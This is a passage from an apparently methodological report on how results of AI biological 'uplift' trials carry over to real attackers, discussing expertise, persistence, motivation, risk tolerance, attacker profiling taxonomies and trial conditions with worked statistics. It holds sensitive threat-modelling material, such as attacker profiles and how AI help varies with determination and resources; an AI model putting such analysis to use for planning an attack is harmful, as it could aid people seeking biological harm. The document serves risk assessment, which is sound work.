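| OpenAI | Experts and students | Written answers | GPT-4 |
| Active Site | Novices | Laboratory work | Mid-2025 models |
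| Scale AI and SecureBio | Novices | Computer-based problems | Mostly 2025 models |
| Anthropic | Experts | Written protocols | Claude Mythos Preview |

Let $\Delta(e, k, m)$ be the average effect for people with expertise $e$, on task $k$, with model $m$. The gap between the Anthropic and Active Site results is then the sum of three differences:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\Delta(\text{expert, protocol, Mythos}) - \Delta(\text{novice, laboratory, 2025}) \\
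&= [\Delta(\text{expert, protocol, Mythos}) - \Delta(\text{novice, protocol, Mythos})] \\
&\quad + [\Delta(\text{novice, protocol, Mythos}) - \Delta(\text{novice, laboratory, Mythos})] \\
&\quad + [\Delta(\text{novice, laboratory, Mythos}) - \Delta(\text{novice, laboratory, 2025})].
\end{aligned}$$

The first bracket is the effect of expertise, the second is the effect of changing the task and the third is the effect of changing the model. Calculating any of them requires results for novices using Mythos Preview, which neither trial provides. The total could be positive even if experts gain less than novices, provided that newer models are much better or AI helps more with writing than with laboratory work. The decomposition also assumes a common outcome, but Anthropic counted errors in documents, while Hong and colleagues counted people who completed physical tasks.

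A trial that recruited both groups would avoid the problem. Researchers rarely rerun a trial with a new model because, unlike a benchmark, a trial requires new participants each time (Paskov et al.). Recruiting experts adds to the cost. No public trial appears to have measured what experts gain from AI in a physical laboratory.

### Whether expert uplift matters more

Some assessors worry more about experts than about novices, because an expert needs less help to become dangerous. Experts may also benefit more from the same model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people with domain knowledge can ask precise questions and recognise wrong answers, while novices may not know what to ask next.

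The argument does not require experts to gain more than novices at each step. Suppose an attack succeeds only if ten independent steps all succeed. AI raises a novice's chance of success at each step from 50% to 60%, and an expert's from 80% to 90%.

| | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | $0.5^{10} \approx 0.1\%$ | $0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$ | 0.5 points | 6.2 |
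| Expert | $0.8^{10} \approx 10.7\%$ | $0.9^{10} \approx 34.9\%$ | 24.1 points | 3.2 |

The novice and the expert each gain ten percentage points per step, but the expert's chance of completing the attack rises by almost 50 times as many points. A trial that reported only ratios would make novices seem the greater concern.

Experts might gain less at each step, since they already know much of the information a model could provide. If AI raised their success per step only from 80% to 82%, their chance of completing the attack would still rise by about 3 percentage points, six times the novice's gain. But with these numbers, novices would account for more of the additional successes if more than six of them attempted an attack for every expert. The case for concentrating on experts therefore depends partly on how many attackers of each kind there are.

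Anthropic has shifted its focus to experts for a different reason. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, the company already treats several of its models as able to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds. It therefore concentrates on whether models can replace expert researchers or speed up their work. The reviewers urge Anthropic to run more evaluations with human participants, and evidence of this kind is most limited for expert work.

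### Skill with AI

Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that results depend heavily on *AI literacy*, meaning how well people write prompts, interpret the output and combine AI with other tools. One practitioner who worked at an AI company expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning about it. Another warned that repeating a study with the same group six months later would give different results, because the participants would be more familiar with the models.

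Zhang's results suggest that skill could matter a lot. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI averaged 25.3%, while models alone scored 49.2%, so a novice who had submitted a model's answers could have roughly doubled their score. Zhang also found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

The same habit could be harmful in a laboratory, where the models in the Active Site trial often gave wrong advice. Skill with AI therefore includes knowing when to trust it, which depends on the task and the model. A single score for "AI experience" may not capture this, because someone who writes emails with a chatbot every day could report a lot of experience and still be poor at spotting a faulty protocol.

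This may help explain why, contrary to the practitioners' expectations, more experienced users appeared to gain less in the Active Site estimates. The interval is wide enough that chance is at least as good an explanation. Either way, an assessor who believes attackers are skilled AI users cannot use these data to adjust the result upwards.

Researchers who spoke to Paskov and colleagues dealt with differences in AI literacy in several ways, which affect transport differently. Training every participant, or admitting only proficient ones, changes the population whose effect the trial measures. That is useful if attackers are proficient, but the trial then can't estimate the effect among unskilled users. Measuring skill before randomisation and balancing the arms within each skill level keeps both skilled and unskilled people in the trial, so an assessor can later weight the results by whatever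 mix seems right for attackers. This requires enough participants at each level, which again raises the problem of sample size.

### How developers describe attackers

The characteristics that trials record are useful only if someone can describe attackers on the same measures. AI developers' safety policies are an obvious place to look for such descriptions, since they state which misuse the developers want to prevent. James Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' policies as of April 2026.

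Education and expertise appear most often. Anthropic's policy refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, and Microsoft's refers to experts with doctoral-level education. Trials can easily record both characteristics. Most of Active Site's volunteers were undergraduates, and nearly nine in ten studied science or technology, so their education matches Anthropic's description reasonably well.

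Other descriptions are harder to use. Google DeepMind's policy mentions "low to medium resourced actors" and Meta's mentions "high-skilled actors", but James Zhang points out that developers often leave such labels undefined. Without definitions, two companies could test a model against different attackers and report the results in the same words. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no particular attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks. The policy of Magic, which develops coding models, has the most specific description: a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing.

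To remedy this, he proposes a taxonomy of six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. The table compares these attributes with what researchers recorded or held fixed in the Active Site trial.

| Attribute | Range of tiers | Counterpart in the Active Site trial |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Writing prompts to inventing new methods | Self-reported AI experience and amount of use, but everyone used ordinary commercial models |
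| Prior domain knowledge | None to mastery | Biology experience score and field of study, among novices only |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster to an institution of 100 or more | None: everyone worked alone |
| Operational infrastructure | Public resources to large dedicated facilities | None: everyone had the same equipped laboratory |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 to over $10 million | None: the trial supplied the materials |
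| Time horizon | Under a day to over six months | None: everyone had the same eight weeks |

Of the six characteristics, only domain knowledge and technical sophistication have a counterpart in the trial that varied between volunteers, and the trial covered only the lower end of both. The other four were the same for all volunteers, so reweighting cannot adjust for them. The tiers allow $5^5 \times 4 = 12{,}500$ combinations, of which Active Site's volunteers can have represented only a handful.

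One of James Zhang's example attacker profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher with training in microbiology, who works alone for several months with access to a university laboratory and has little money. Volunteers in the Active Site trial also worked alone in a well-equipped laboratory, for two months, but the trial admitted only novices. Zhang suggests testing this profile by giving doctoral or postdoctoral researchers planning tasks instead of questions about facts the attacker already knows.

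In its system card for the later model Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. That may well be right, but these trials cannot confirm it because their volunteers all had the same resources.

The taxonomy also draws on records of past attacks. An assessor could use these records to rule out implausible assumptions about attackers, but not to calculate reliable weights for transporting trial effects to a current threat. The taxonomy's financial tiers are based partly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. For planning time, it uses a database of 1,360 American terrorism cases, only 272 of which had usable dates. Like police and court records, these sources cover only known attackers, and most of the cases predate modern AI. Because the sources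 are separate, they also do not show how often the same attacker has money, expertise and time.

Treating the six attributes as $X$ is also difficult because James Zhang chose them for helping people cause harm, so they probably predict success but do not necessarily modify the effect. A list of effect modifiers might also have to include traits that are not capacities, such as persistence after repeated failure, which the taxonomy omits.

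## Motivation, persistence and risk tolerance

Attackers may differ from volunteers in how much they want to succeed, how they respond to failure and what they are willing to risk. Trials would understate AI's effect if determined attackers get more out of it than volunteers do, but overstate it if those attackers would manage without AI. Uplift trials have hardly measured these traits, so much of the evidence comes from experiments on other tasks.

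### What the three traits are

*Motivation* is how much a person wants to complete the task. Researchers use payment to increase motivation, but it may increase the wrong kind. In the Active Site trial, someone who had privately given up on a task would have earned the same hourly rate as someone still working hard at it.

*Persistence* is a disposition to try again after failing. How long people work and how many attempts they make also depend on other things, such as how soon they succeed. In the Active Site trial, people who succeeded at cell culture took a median of three attempts with AI and four without it. Those with AI may have needed fewer attempts without being less persistent. Persistence also differs from the time an attacker has available, which James Zhang's taxonomy does include.

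*Risk tolerance* is a willingness to accept a known chance of loss for a possible gain. A risk-tolerant person and someone who underestimates the risk might both follow a chatbot's dubious instructions, but an accurate warning would stop only the second. People who tolerate one risk may not tolerate others, so someone prepared to go to prison may still be very careful with their only sample.

If attackers have more of a trait than volunteers, the trial's difference in success rates between arms is a biased estimate for attackers only if the trait is an effect modifier on the difference scale. This means that the difference varies with the trait. A trait that raises the success rate by the same number of percentage points in both arms leaves the difference unchanged but generally changes the ratio of the two rates.

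### Two arguments about determined attackers

The argument that trials understate the effect of AI on determined attackers needs four premises:

1. Attackers are more determined than volunteers.
2. Determined people use AI more, or use it better, for instance by questioning doubtful answers.
3. Using AI in this way makes them more likely to succeed.
4. The same determination would help them less if they had no AI.

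A determined person without AI also reads more papers and watches more videos. If this extra effort improves results by the same amount in both arms, the difference the trial measures between arms also applies to determined people.

The argument that trials overstate the effect starts from the same premise about attackers and adds two others:

1. Attackers are more determined than volunteers.
2. Determined people are more likely to succeed without AI.
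3. Their extra successes without AI are ones that AI would otherwise have made possible.

How much AI could help more determined people depends on the task. More than half of Active Site's internet arm succeeded at cell culture, so a more determined group might have left AI little to add. Only 6.6% of that arm completed the core sequence, so even people several times as likely to succeed would still fail often enough for AI to help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that states and other well-resourced groups may gain less from AI in relative terms because they already do well, but that a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

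Malicious actors are not necessarily more persistent than trial volunteers, though the arguments assume they are. People who have carried out a serious attack were evidently determined, but many others who would like to cause harm probably lose interest or give up early. If the target population includes everyone who makes an attempt, its average member could be less persistent than a volunteer who attends 37 of 39 laboratory sessions.

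### How persistence changes the effect

A simple model shows that both arguments can be right, for different tasks. Let $p$ be the chance that a single attempt succeeds and $s$ the chance that a person gives up after a failure. A persistent person has a low $s$. The person's chance $P$ of succeeding eventually satisfies

$$P = p + (1-p)(1-s)P,$$

because they either succeed at once or fail, carry on and face the same situation again. Solving for $P$ gives

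$$P = \frac{p}{p + s(1-p)}.$$

Suppose AI raises the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 10% for everyone, however persistent they are.

| Chance of giving up after a failure | Eventual success without AI | Eventual success with AI | Difference, in points | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5% | 18.2% | 8.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 34.5% | 52.6% | 18.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 84.0% | 91.7% | 7.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

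AI's effect on the share of people who succeed grows with persistence at first, because people who keep trying benefit more from better odds on each attempt. It then shrinks, because very persistent people nearly all succeed without AI. Suppose AI raises the chance of success on each attempt from 5% to 10%. If volunteers give up after 10% of their failures and attackers after 1%, the effect would be 18.1 percentage points among volunteers in a trial and 7.7 among attackers.

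For a much harder task, the bias reverses. If AI raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.1% to 0.2%, the effect is about 1 percentage point among the same volunteers and 7.6 percentage points among the same attackers. Serious attacks are presumably closer to this case, which supports the argument that trials understate uplift. An assessor who applies a result from an easy proxy task to a hard attack could get the direction of the bias wrong.

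The ratio falls steadily as persistence rises, while the odds ratio does not change. The odds of eventual success are $p / [s(1-p)]$, so $s$ cancels when the odds with AI are divided by the odds without it. In this model, persistence is therefore an effect modifier on the difference and ratio scales but not on the odds ratio scale. The odds ratio is still not safe to carry over in practice, because the odds ratio for a group with mixed levels of persistence is generally closer to 1 than the odds ratio for its members. The model also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but someone who lacks a skill that neither practice nor AI can supply will fail every time.

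### The Los Alamos pilot

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* gives a small real example of what a second attempt can do. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no experience of laboratory biology spent about three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five of them, chosen at random, could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, while the other five could use only the internet. Anyone who failed could try again.

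| | Internet | AI and internet | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all stages at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40 |
| Completed all stages within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 20 |

The gap halved, as the model predicts for a task that persistent people can manage without AI. But each person accounts for 20 points, so chance could easily explain the change. An expert also advised people who got stuck, which may have helped the internet group more than persistence did. Chemical analysis later failed to find the protein in one apparently successful sample from each group.

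The Los Alamos researchers consider statistical tests unsuited to uplift studies, partly because participants vary widely in aptitude, disposition and motivation. They prefer detailed observation of how people use AI and where they go wrong. They still suggest basing sample size on persistence, with about $1/s$ people in the AI arm, where $s$ is the chance that an attacker stops using AI after a recent failure. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of stopping, that means at least 100 people, which they hope would be enough to detect successes that occur about 1% of the time.

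An attacker with a 1% chance of stopping after each failure would make 100 attempts on average if none succeeded, so the rule roughly matches one attacker's attempts to one attempt each by 100 volunteers. But a single attacker can learn from each failure or repeat the same mistake 100 times, while the volunteers differ in ability. If each volunteer has a 1% chance of success, there is still a 37% chance that nobody in the arm succeeds. The rule also does not address how precisely a trial would estimate the difference between its arms.

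### Attendance in the Active Site trial

Regular attendance is the closest measure of persistence in the Active Site results. Hong and colleagues defined it as attending at least 35 of 39 sessions, and 25 of the 153 volunteers fell short. The table gives the results for cell culture. Its last row covers those who fell short, and is calculated by subtracting the regular attenders' results from those of the whole trial.

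| | Internet | AI | Difference, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 13.5 | 1.25 |
| Regular attenders | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 17.2 | 1.28 |
| Others | 2 of 12 (16.7%) | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | −1.3 | 0.92 |

The larger effect among regular attenders is little evidence that persistent people gain more from AI. People who stopped coming could hardly succeed in either arm, so leaving them out raises both success rates and widens the gap between them. If AI had no effect on the 16% who attended too little, the effect among the rest would be $13.5 / 0.84 \approx 16.1$ points, which accounts for most of the rise from 13.5 to 17.2. On the ratio scale, the result for regular attenders is almost the same as for everyone.

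The numbers are also too small to show that the effect differs between the two groups. The estimated effects are 18.5 points apart, with a 95% interval from roughly −14 to 51.

Even a precise estimate would describe attendance, which depends on jobs, illness and money as well as persistence. Regular attenders came to an average of 38.9 of 39 sessions, so attendance cannot distinguish the most persistent of them from people who came for the pay. Volunteers could also meet the standard by succeeding at all five tasks, without attending 35 sessions, so it does not purely measure attendance.

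AI may also have affected who kept attending. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) had a similar difficulty. In its first experiment, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, and some of them could use GPT-5 for the first 12 but not the last three. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, because weak participants could get the answers from GPT-5. Among those who remained, the AI group solved 57% of the last three problems and the control group solved 74%.

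In a second experiment with 667 people, the researchers instead screened participants with a test that everyone took without AI. This excluded similar shares of both groups, and the gap on the final problems fell from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%). The second experiment differed in other ways too, so the new screening may not explain the whole reduction. But the result is a reason to be wary of selecting participants by anything they do after getting AI.

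### AI can change persistence

Liu and colleagues also measured giving up directly, by letting people skip problems without penalty. People skipped fewer problems while they had AI. Once they lost it, they skipped more than the control group. The rates were 20% against 11% in the first experiment and 10% against 7% in the second, where the difference could be due to chance. The increase was concentrated among those who had mainly asked the AI for answers. They skipped 13% of the final problems, compared with 5% among people who had asked for hints. However, people chose how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups could explain this.

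These sessions lasted about 15 minutes and involved school arithmetic, which is very different from months of laboratory work. But they show that persistence observed during a trial can result partly from AI access. The same may be true of motivation. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites research finding that working with AI can improve people's performance while undermining their own interest in the work.

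An assessor who wants to include persistence in $X$ therefore needs a measure of it from before random assignment. The second fractions experiment recorded one, the number of problems people skipped in the initial test. Uplift researchers could give volunteers a frustrating practical exercise before assignment and record how long they keep trying. They would still have to guess how attackers would behave in the same exercise.

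Active Site's surveys came closer to measuring these traits than its main results suggest. Volunteers completed questionnaires on perfectionism and on *self-efficacy*, meaning confidence in one's ability to reach goals. Average self-efficacy was 3.8 out of 5 in the internet arm and 3.9 in the AI arm. Hong and colleagues did not report whether either trait changed the effect of AI. Both are imperfect substitutes for persistence, because a confident person may give up quickly and a perfectionist may never finish. Volunteers completed these questionnaires, like the trial's other baseline surveys, after several days of AI use.

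### What payment can do

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may have a "dramatic effect" on participants' performance. It advises researchers to aim to match attackers' motivation, perhaps by paying an hourly wage that suits participants' skills and bonuses for reaching milestones. This guidance draws on interviews with people who have run uplift studies, and it concerns performance rather than the effect of AI.

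According to the standard, bonuses may also tempt participants to break the rules, for example by using AI at home while in the control arm. This would tend to shrink the measured effect if the AI was helpful. Raising pay to make volunteers more like attackers may therefore worsen the estimate for the volunteers themselves.

The Los Alamos researchers are less worried about motivation. They expect most uplift studies to recruit college students, who they assume are already highly motivated. They caution that pay could attract people who want the money and therefore approach the task differently. Participants in their own pilot were laboratory employees, so it provides no evidence about students. Students who work hard for their degrees may still not care much about culturing cells for a study.

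Low motivation is especially hard to detect when almost everyone fails. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned a biological task with help from either Beam, a model awaiting release, or Kimi K3, an existing one. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. The average scores were 0.4 and 6.6, and only three people scored above zero. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help. But a participant could score zero after working hard or after barely trying, and only the first would be much evidence about a determined attacker. The researchers also excluded a participant who did not finish the study, although giving up is an outcome an assessor would want to know about.

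### Experiments that varied both pay and AI

Researchers can test whether motivation changes the effect of AI by randomising both AI access and pay. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did this in three experiments with about 800 people each, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer any question. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Half the participants had money at stake. They gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

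| Experiment | Stakes | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Effect of AI, in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | No | 28% | 10% | −18 | 0.36 |
| Study 2 | Yes | 33% | 17% | −16 | 0.52 |
| Study 3 | No | 28% | 11% | −17 | 0.39 |
| Study 3 | Yes | 27% | 16% | −11 | 0.59 |
| Study 4 | No | 27% | 7% | −20 | 0.26 |
| Study 4 | Yes | 27% | 14% | −13 | 0.52 |

AI lowered accuracy in every row, but it did less harm when people had money at stake. In Studies 3 and 4, stakes reduced the harm by six or seven points, more than chance would readily explain. In Study 2 the difference hardly moved, because stakes also improved the answers of people without AI. The ratio of accuracy with AI to accuracy without it rose in all three experiments. In Study 2, motivation therefore appears to modify the effect on the ratio scale, with little sign of this on the difference scale.

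People with stakes did better with a bad AI adviser by relying on it less, which does not fit the premise that motivated people use AI more. In Studies 2 and 3, where people could choose whether to consult the AI, those with stakes asked for its advice less often. In Study 3, they asked 4.5 times in six questions, compared with 5.3 for people without stakes. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, and people with stakes were better at overriding it.

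In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people across three experiments puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and secretly controlled whether the AI's advice was accurate. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 25 points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with having no AI. A later experiment added payment and feedback for each puzzle. Accurate AI amplified the gains from these incentives, while faulty AI lowered accuracy with or without them. Because payment and feedback were introduced together, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

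Both sets of experiments lend some support to the premise that determination helps more with AI than without it, and so to the view that trials with weakly motivated volunteers understate what AI can do for motivated people. Incentives increased the benefit of good advice in one set and usually reduced the harm of bad advice in the other. But the tasks took minutes, and the film experiments offered only small payments. A few cents can persuade someone to think twice about an answer, which is very different from the motivation that keeps an attacker working for months. The sizes of these effects therefore cannot be carried over to a laboratory trial.

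An uplift trial could measure how pay changes the effect of AI on its own task by offering a large bonus for success to half of the volunteers in each arm. But a trial the size of Active Site's would estimate that change with a standard error of about 16 points. An assessor would still have to judge whether a large bonus motivates people in the same way as a cause or a grudge.

### Risk-tolerant attackers and wrong advice

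Risk tolerance could either increase or reduce the effect of AI. A risk-tolerant person may act on wrong advice before checking it, which matters if the advice is often wrong and mistakes are hard to recover from. They may also try more of the routes an AI suggests, which helps if at least one works and failed attempts set them back little.

Suppose bold and cautious people do equally well without AI. With AI, a bold person acts on each suggestion immediately and succeeds in 30% of attempts. A cautious person checks the advice first, which makes each attempt take three times as long, and succeeds in 50%. If they have materials for only one attempt, AI raises the cautious person's chance of success by 20 points more than the bold person's. If time is the only limit and allows six quick attempts or two careful ones, the bold person's chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.7^6 \approx 88\%$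 and the cautious person's is $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$, so AI helps the bold person more, by 13 points.

Active Site's volunteers could attempt each task as often as they liked with materials the trial supplied, so they could recover from mistakes that might end an attacker's project. If attackers are bolder than volunteers, such a trial could overstate the effect of AI on those who get fewer attempts and understate it for those who get plenty.

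The film experiments show how easily one can mistake misjudgement for risk tolerance. When gains and losses are equal, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In Study 2, people with AI and money at stake declined to answer just 2% of the time, although only 17% of their answers were correct. But their average confidence was 73.5 out of 100, and someone that confident would have answered even with no special taste for risk. People without AI judged their chances much better. Their average confidence was 37.7, and 33% of their answers were correct.

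AI therefore led people to take bad bets by making them overconfident, which can happen even to people with no appetite for risk. If volunteers and attackers are equally prone to this overconfidence, it does not bias the comparison between them. Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure risk tolerance, so their results do not show whether more risk-tolerant people gain more or less from AI.

### Volunteers who play attackers, and real offenders

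*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes a two-day exercise in which skilled volunteers tried to break into a small business's network and extract valuable data. Candidates took a cybersecurity test to qualify, and 61 people completed the exercise over three rounds. Recruiting this way makes volunteers more like attackers in skill, but it does not give them an attacker's reasons for persisting or expose them to an attacker's risks. The researchers varied features planted in the network, not access to AI, so the exercise cannot show whether such people gain more from AI than students do.

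A study that gave convicted offenders and students the same simulated task would include people closer to the target population. It would have to randomise AI access within both groups, because success rates without AI would not show whether the groups benefit equally from it. If AI raised both groups' success rates by about the same number of percentage points, the assumption that the percentage-point effect carries over from students to offenders would be more credible, at least for offenders like those in the study.

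Offenders recruited for a simulation would be people whom the police had caught and who had then agreed to help researchers. They might bring their skills and habits to the simulation, but they would be working towards a researcher's goal and would not risk arrest if they failed.

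## Operational constraints and the conditions of the trial

Volunteers and attackers have different personal characteristics, and they also work in different places and under different rules. Reweighting the volunteers corrects only for the differences in personal characteristics.

To separate the two kinds of difference, let $Y^{r,a}$ be the outcome a person would have with AI access $a$, working under the trial's conditions ($r=1$) or under those attackers face ($r=0$). The gap between the effect an assessor wants and the effect a trial measures is then

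$$\begin{aligned}
&E[Y^{0,1}-Y^{0,0}\mid R=0] - E[Y^{1,1}-Y^{1,0}\mid R=1] \\
&= \underbrace{E[Y^{1,1}-Y^{1,0}\mid R=0] - E[Y^{1,1}-Y^{1,0}\mid R=1]}_{\text{different people, same conditions}} \\
&\quad + \underbrace{E[Y^{0,1}-Y^{0,0}\mid R=0] - E[Y^{1,1}-Y^{1,0}\mid R=0]}_{\text{same people, different conditions}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The table gives invented values for the three effects in this expression.

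| Who | Working conditions | Gain from AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | The trial's | 10 |
| Attackers | The trial's | 14 |
| Attackers | Their own | 3 |

Here, adjusting perfectly for differences between people would move the estimate from 10 points to 14, further from the true value of 3. Reaching 3 also requires assumptions about the treatment and the setting.

### Versions of AI access

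The consistency condition equates the outcome of a person who has AI access with a single potential outcome, $Y^1$. That makes sense only if "AI access" is one treatment, or if its versions work equally well. A version includes the model, the interface, any added tools and the safeguards. With $Y^{(k)}$ for the outcome under the trial's version and $Y^{(k^*)}$ for the outcome under the version attackers would use, an assessor who carries over the result has to assume that

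$$E[Y^{(k)} \mid R=1] = E[Y^{(k^*)} \mid R=1],$$

meaning that the same volunteers would have done equally well with either.

The set of available models changed even during the Active Site trial. Hong and colleagues gave the AI arm access to GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, and the trial ended on 22 August. Its result is an average over that changing set, though most of the models were available for all eight weeks.

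The best evidence that the version matters comes from a transcript analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND. They examined a DNA assembly task with a computational step, in which participants chose fragments from a supplied library and picked an assembly method, and a bench step, in which they did the assembly by hand. Of the 77 people in the AI arm, 60 requested materials. The original analysis recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones, but only 12 produced the correct DNA. On those figures, about four in five failed at the bench, which seemed to show that AI could not make up for a lack of hands-on experience.

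According to the laboratory notebooks, many participants had requested several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination and another four used the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 did, a success rate of 41% instead of 21%.

2026 models no longer make several of the older models' mistakes. Suppose one of them had led all 60 people to the right fragments and method. If they had all succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have finished, or 32% of the arm instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose wrongly may also have been clumsier or less careful at the bench. If the 31 who chose wrongly had succeeded half as often, about 18 people would have finished, or 24%. Both estimates change only the model's advice and keep the same participants,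 laboratory and task. This was also the only task that a smaller share of the AI arm than of the internet arm finished, so a better model could have reversed the direction of the effect.

Transcript analysis cannot show how many people would have finished, so researchers have to randomise the model version to find out. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that did this. Participants spent eight hours making a model-training script run faster with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This figure comes from a programming task and is weak evidence about laboratory work, but the same design would work there. According to the essay METR (2026) published on the Active Site trial, most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model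 is straightforward once participants are in place. However, adding a model would leave fewer people using each one.

A trial's results also depend on the interface and tools participants use. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the Los Alamos researchers let participants communicate with the model by voice and video, and found that the unpolished interface made some problems worse. They still expect voice and video to be essential to an AI that could help low-skilled people in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate what people could do with tools built on top of the models. Since such tools can take months to appear, a trial of a newly released model will tend to understate what attackers could eventually get from it.

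### Effects of being in a trial

A *trial engagement effect* is the effect that being in a trial has on the outcome, apart from the effect of the assigned treatment. *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials* (Ung, VanderWeele and Dahabreh, 2024) gives medical examples, such as patients who behave differently because researchers are watching them or who receive extra care alongside the treatment. Active Site's volunteers worked on devices that logged their activity. For the DNA task, they could submit samples every day and get test results within 24 hours, whereas an attacker may have no one to tell them that an attempt has failed.

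Most methods for transporting trial results assume that there are no such effects, so that $Y^{1,a} = Y^{0,a}$ for everyone. This is hard to believe of a trial that provides a laboratory. Ung and colleagues show that a weaker assumption will do. Among attackers with each value of $X$, the trial's conditions must not change the average gain from AI:

$$E[Y^{1,1}-Y^{1,0}\mid X=x, R=0] = E[Y^{0,1}-Y^{0,0}\mid X=x, R=0].$$

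This "no interaction" assumption, together with the usual exchangeability and positivity conditions, makes the reweighting formula correct even though being in the trial affects the outcome. For example, the formula would still hold if a supplied laboratory raised everyone's chance of success by 20 percentage points both with and without AI.

As with exchangeability, an assessor who assumes that AI's effect is the same inside and outside the trial generally has to choose between assuming this for differences and assuming it for ratios. On the difference scale, the assumption must fail for any attacker who cannot succeed without the trial's equipment, because AI adds nothing for that person outside the trial, however much it would add inside.

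Ung and colleagues suggest looking for evidence in factorial trials, which randomise two things at once. Their example is a trial of statins in which patients also receive better blood pressure care than they would elsewhere. To judge whether that care changes the effect of statins, they point to HOPE-3, which randomised more than 12,000 people to a statin or a placebo and, separately, to blood pressure drugs or a placebo. It found no strong evidence that the blood pressure drugs changed the statin's relative effect. An uplift trial could likewise randomise AI access and, separately, whether participants get test results on their samples. Estimating how much getting test results changes the effect of AI access would take far more people than Active Site enrolled.

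Some engagement effects differ between the arms because participants know which arm they are in. Between weeks 2 and 8 of the Active Site trial, people in the internet arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people in the AI arm became less convinced that it was helping. People who feel deprived of a useful tool may stop trying, which would inflate the measured effect of AI. Hong and colleagues found similar self-reported effort and frustration in both arms, so any inflation was probably small.

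### Conditions that every volunteer shares

Political scientists have a more explicit way to describe what must carry over from one setting to another. Egami and Hartman (2023), in *Elements of External Validity*, list the features of a setting that change a treatment's effect, which they call context moderators. For an uplift trial these might include equipment, time and access to colleagues. Let $m$ be a particular combination of such features, $c$ the trial's setting and $c^*$ the attackers' setting. Their *contextual exclusion restriction* is

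$$Y^{1,m,c} - Y^{0,m,c} = Y^{1,m,c^*} - Y^{0,m,c^*},$$

where the superscripts give AI access, features and setting. In words, a person with the same equipment, time and colleagues would gain equally from AI in either setting. The restriction fails if the list leaves anything out that matters, such as fear of a police raid.

If the restriction holds, and the people in the two settings are comparable once $M$ and $X$ are taken into account, the transport formula becomes

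$$E[Y^1-Y^0 \mid R=0] = \sum_{m,x} \Delta(m,x)\,P(M=m, X=x \mid R=0),$$

where $\Delta(m,x)$ is the difference between the arms among volunteers with characteristics $x$ who work under conditions $m$. The formula needs a value of $\Delta(m,x)$ for every set of conditions that attackers work under. A trial that puts everyone in one laboratory supplies it for one set.

Huang (2024), in *Overlap Violations in External Validity*, stresses that when a trial includes no one of a certain type, neither later adjustment nor more data on participants can show how the treatment affects people of that type. In her example, a cash-grant programme in northern Uganda raised recipients' vocational training by 337 hours. Weighting the participants to resemble the region's population cut the estimate to 207 hours. But everyone in the experiment had applied for a grant and passed a screening, so they all had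 some initiative. Even with a perfect measure of initiative, researchers could not learn from the experiment how the grants affect people with too little initiative to apply.

According to Huang, the bias depends on what share of the target population the experiment could not represent and how much the effect differs for them. If AI adds 10 points for attackers with a good laboratory and 1 point for the 70% without one, the average is $0.3 \times 10 + 0.7 \times 1 = 3.7$ points. Using the trial's 10 points for everyone overstates the average by $0.7 \times (10-1) = 6.3$ points. Restricting the target to attackers with a good laboratory would avoid this error but leave the other 70% out of the assessment.

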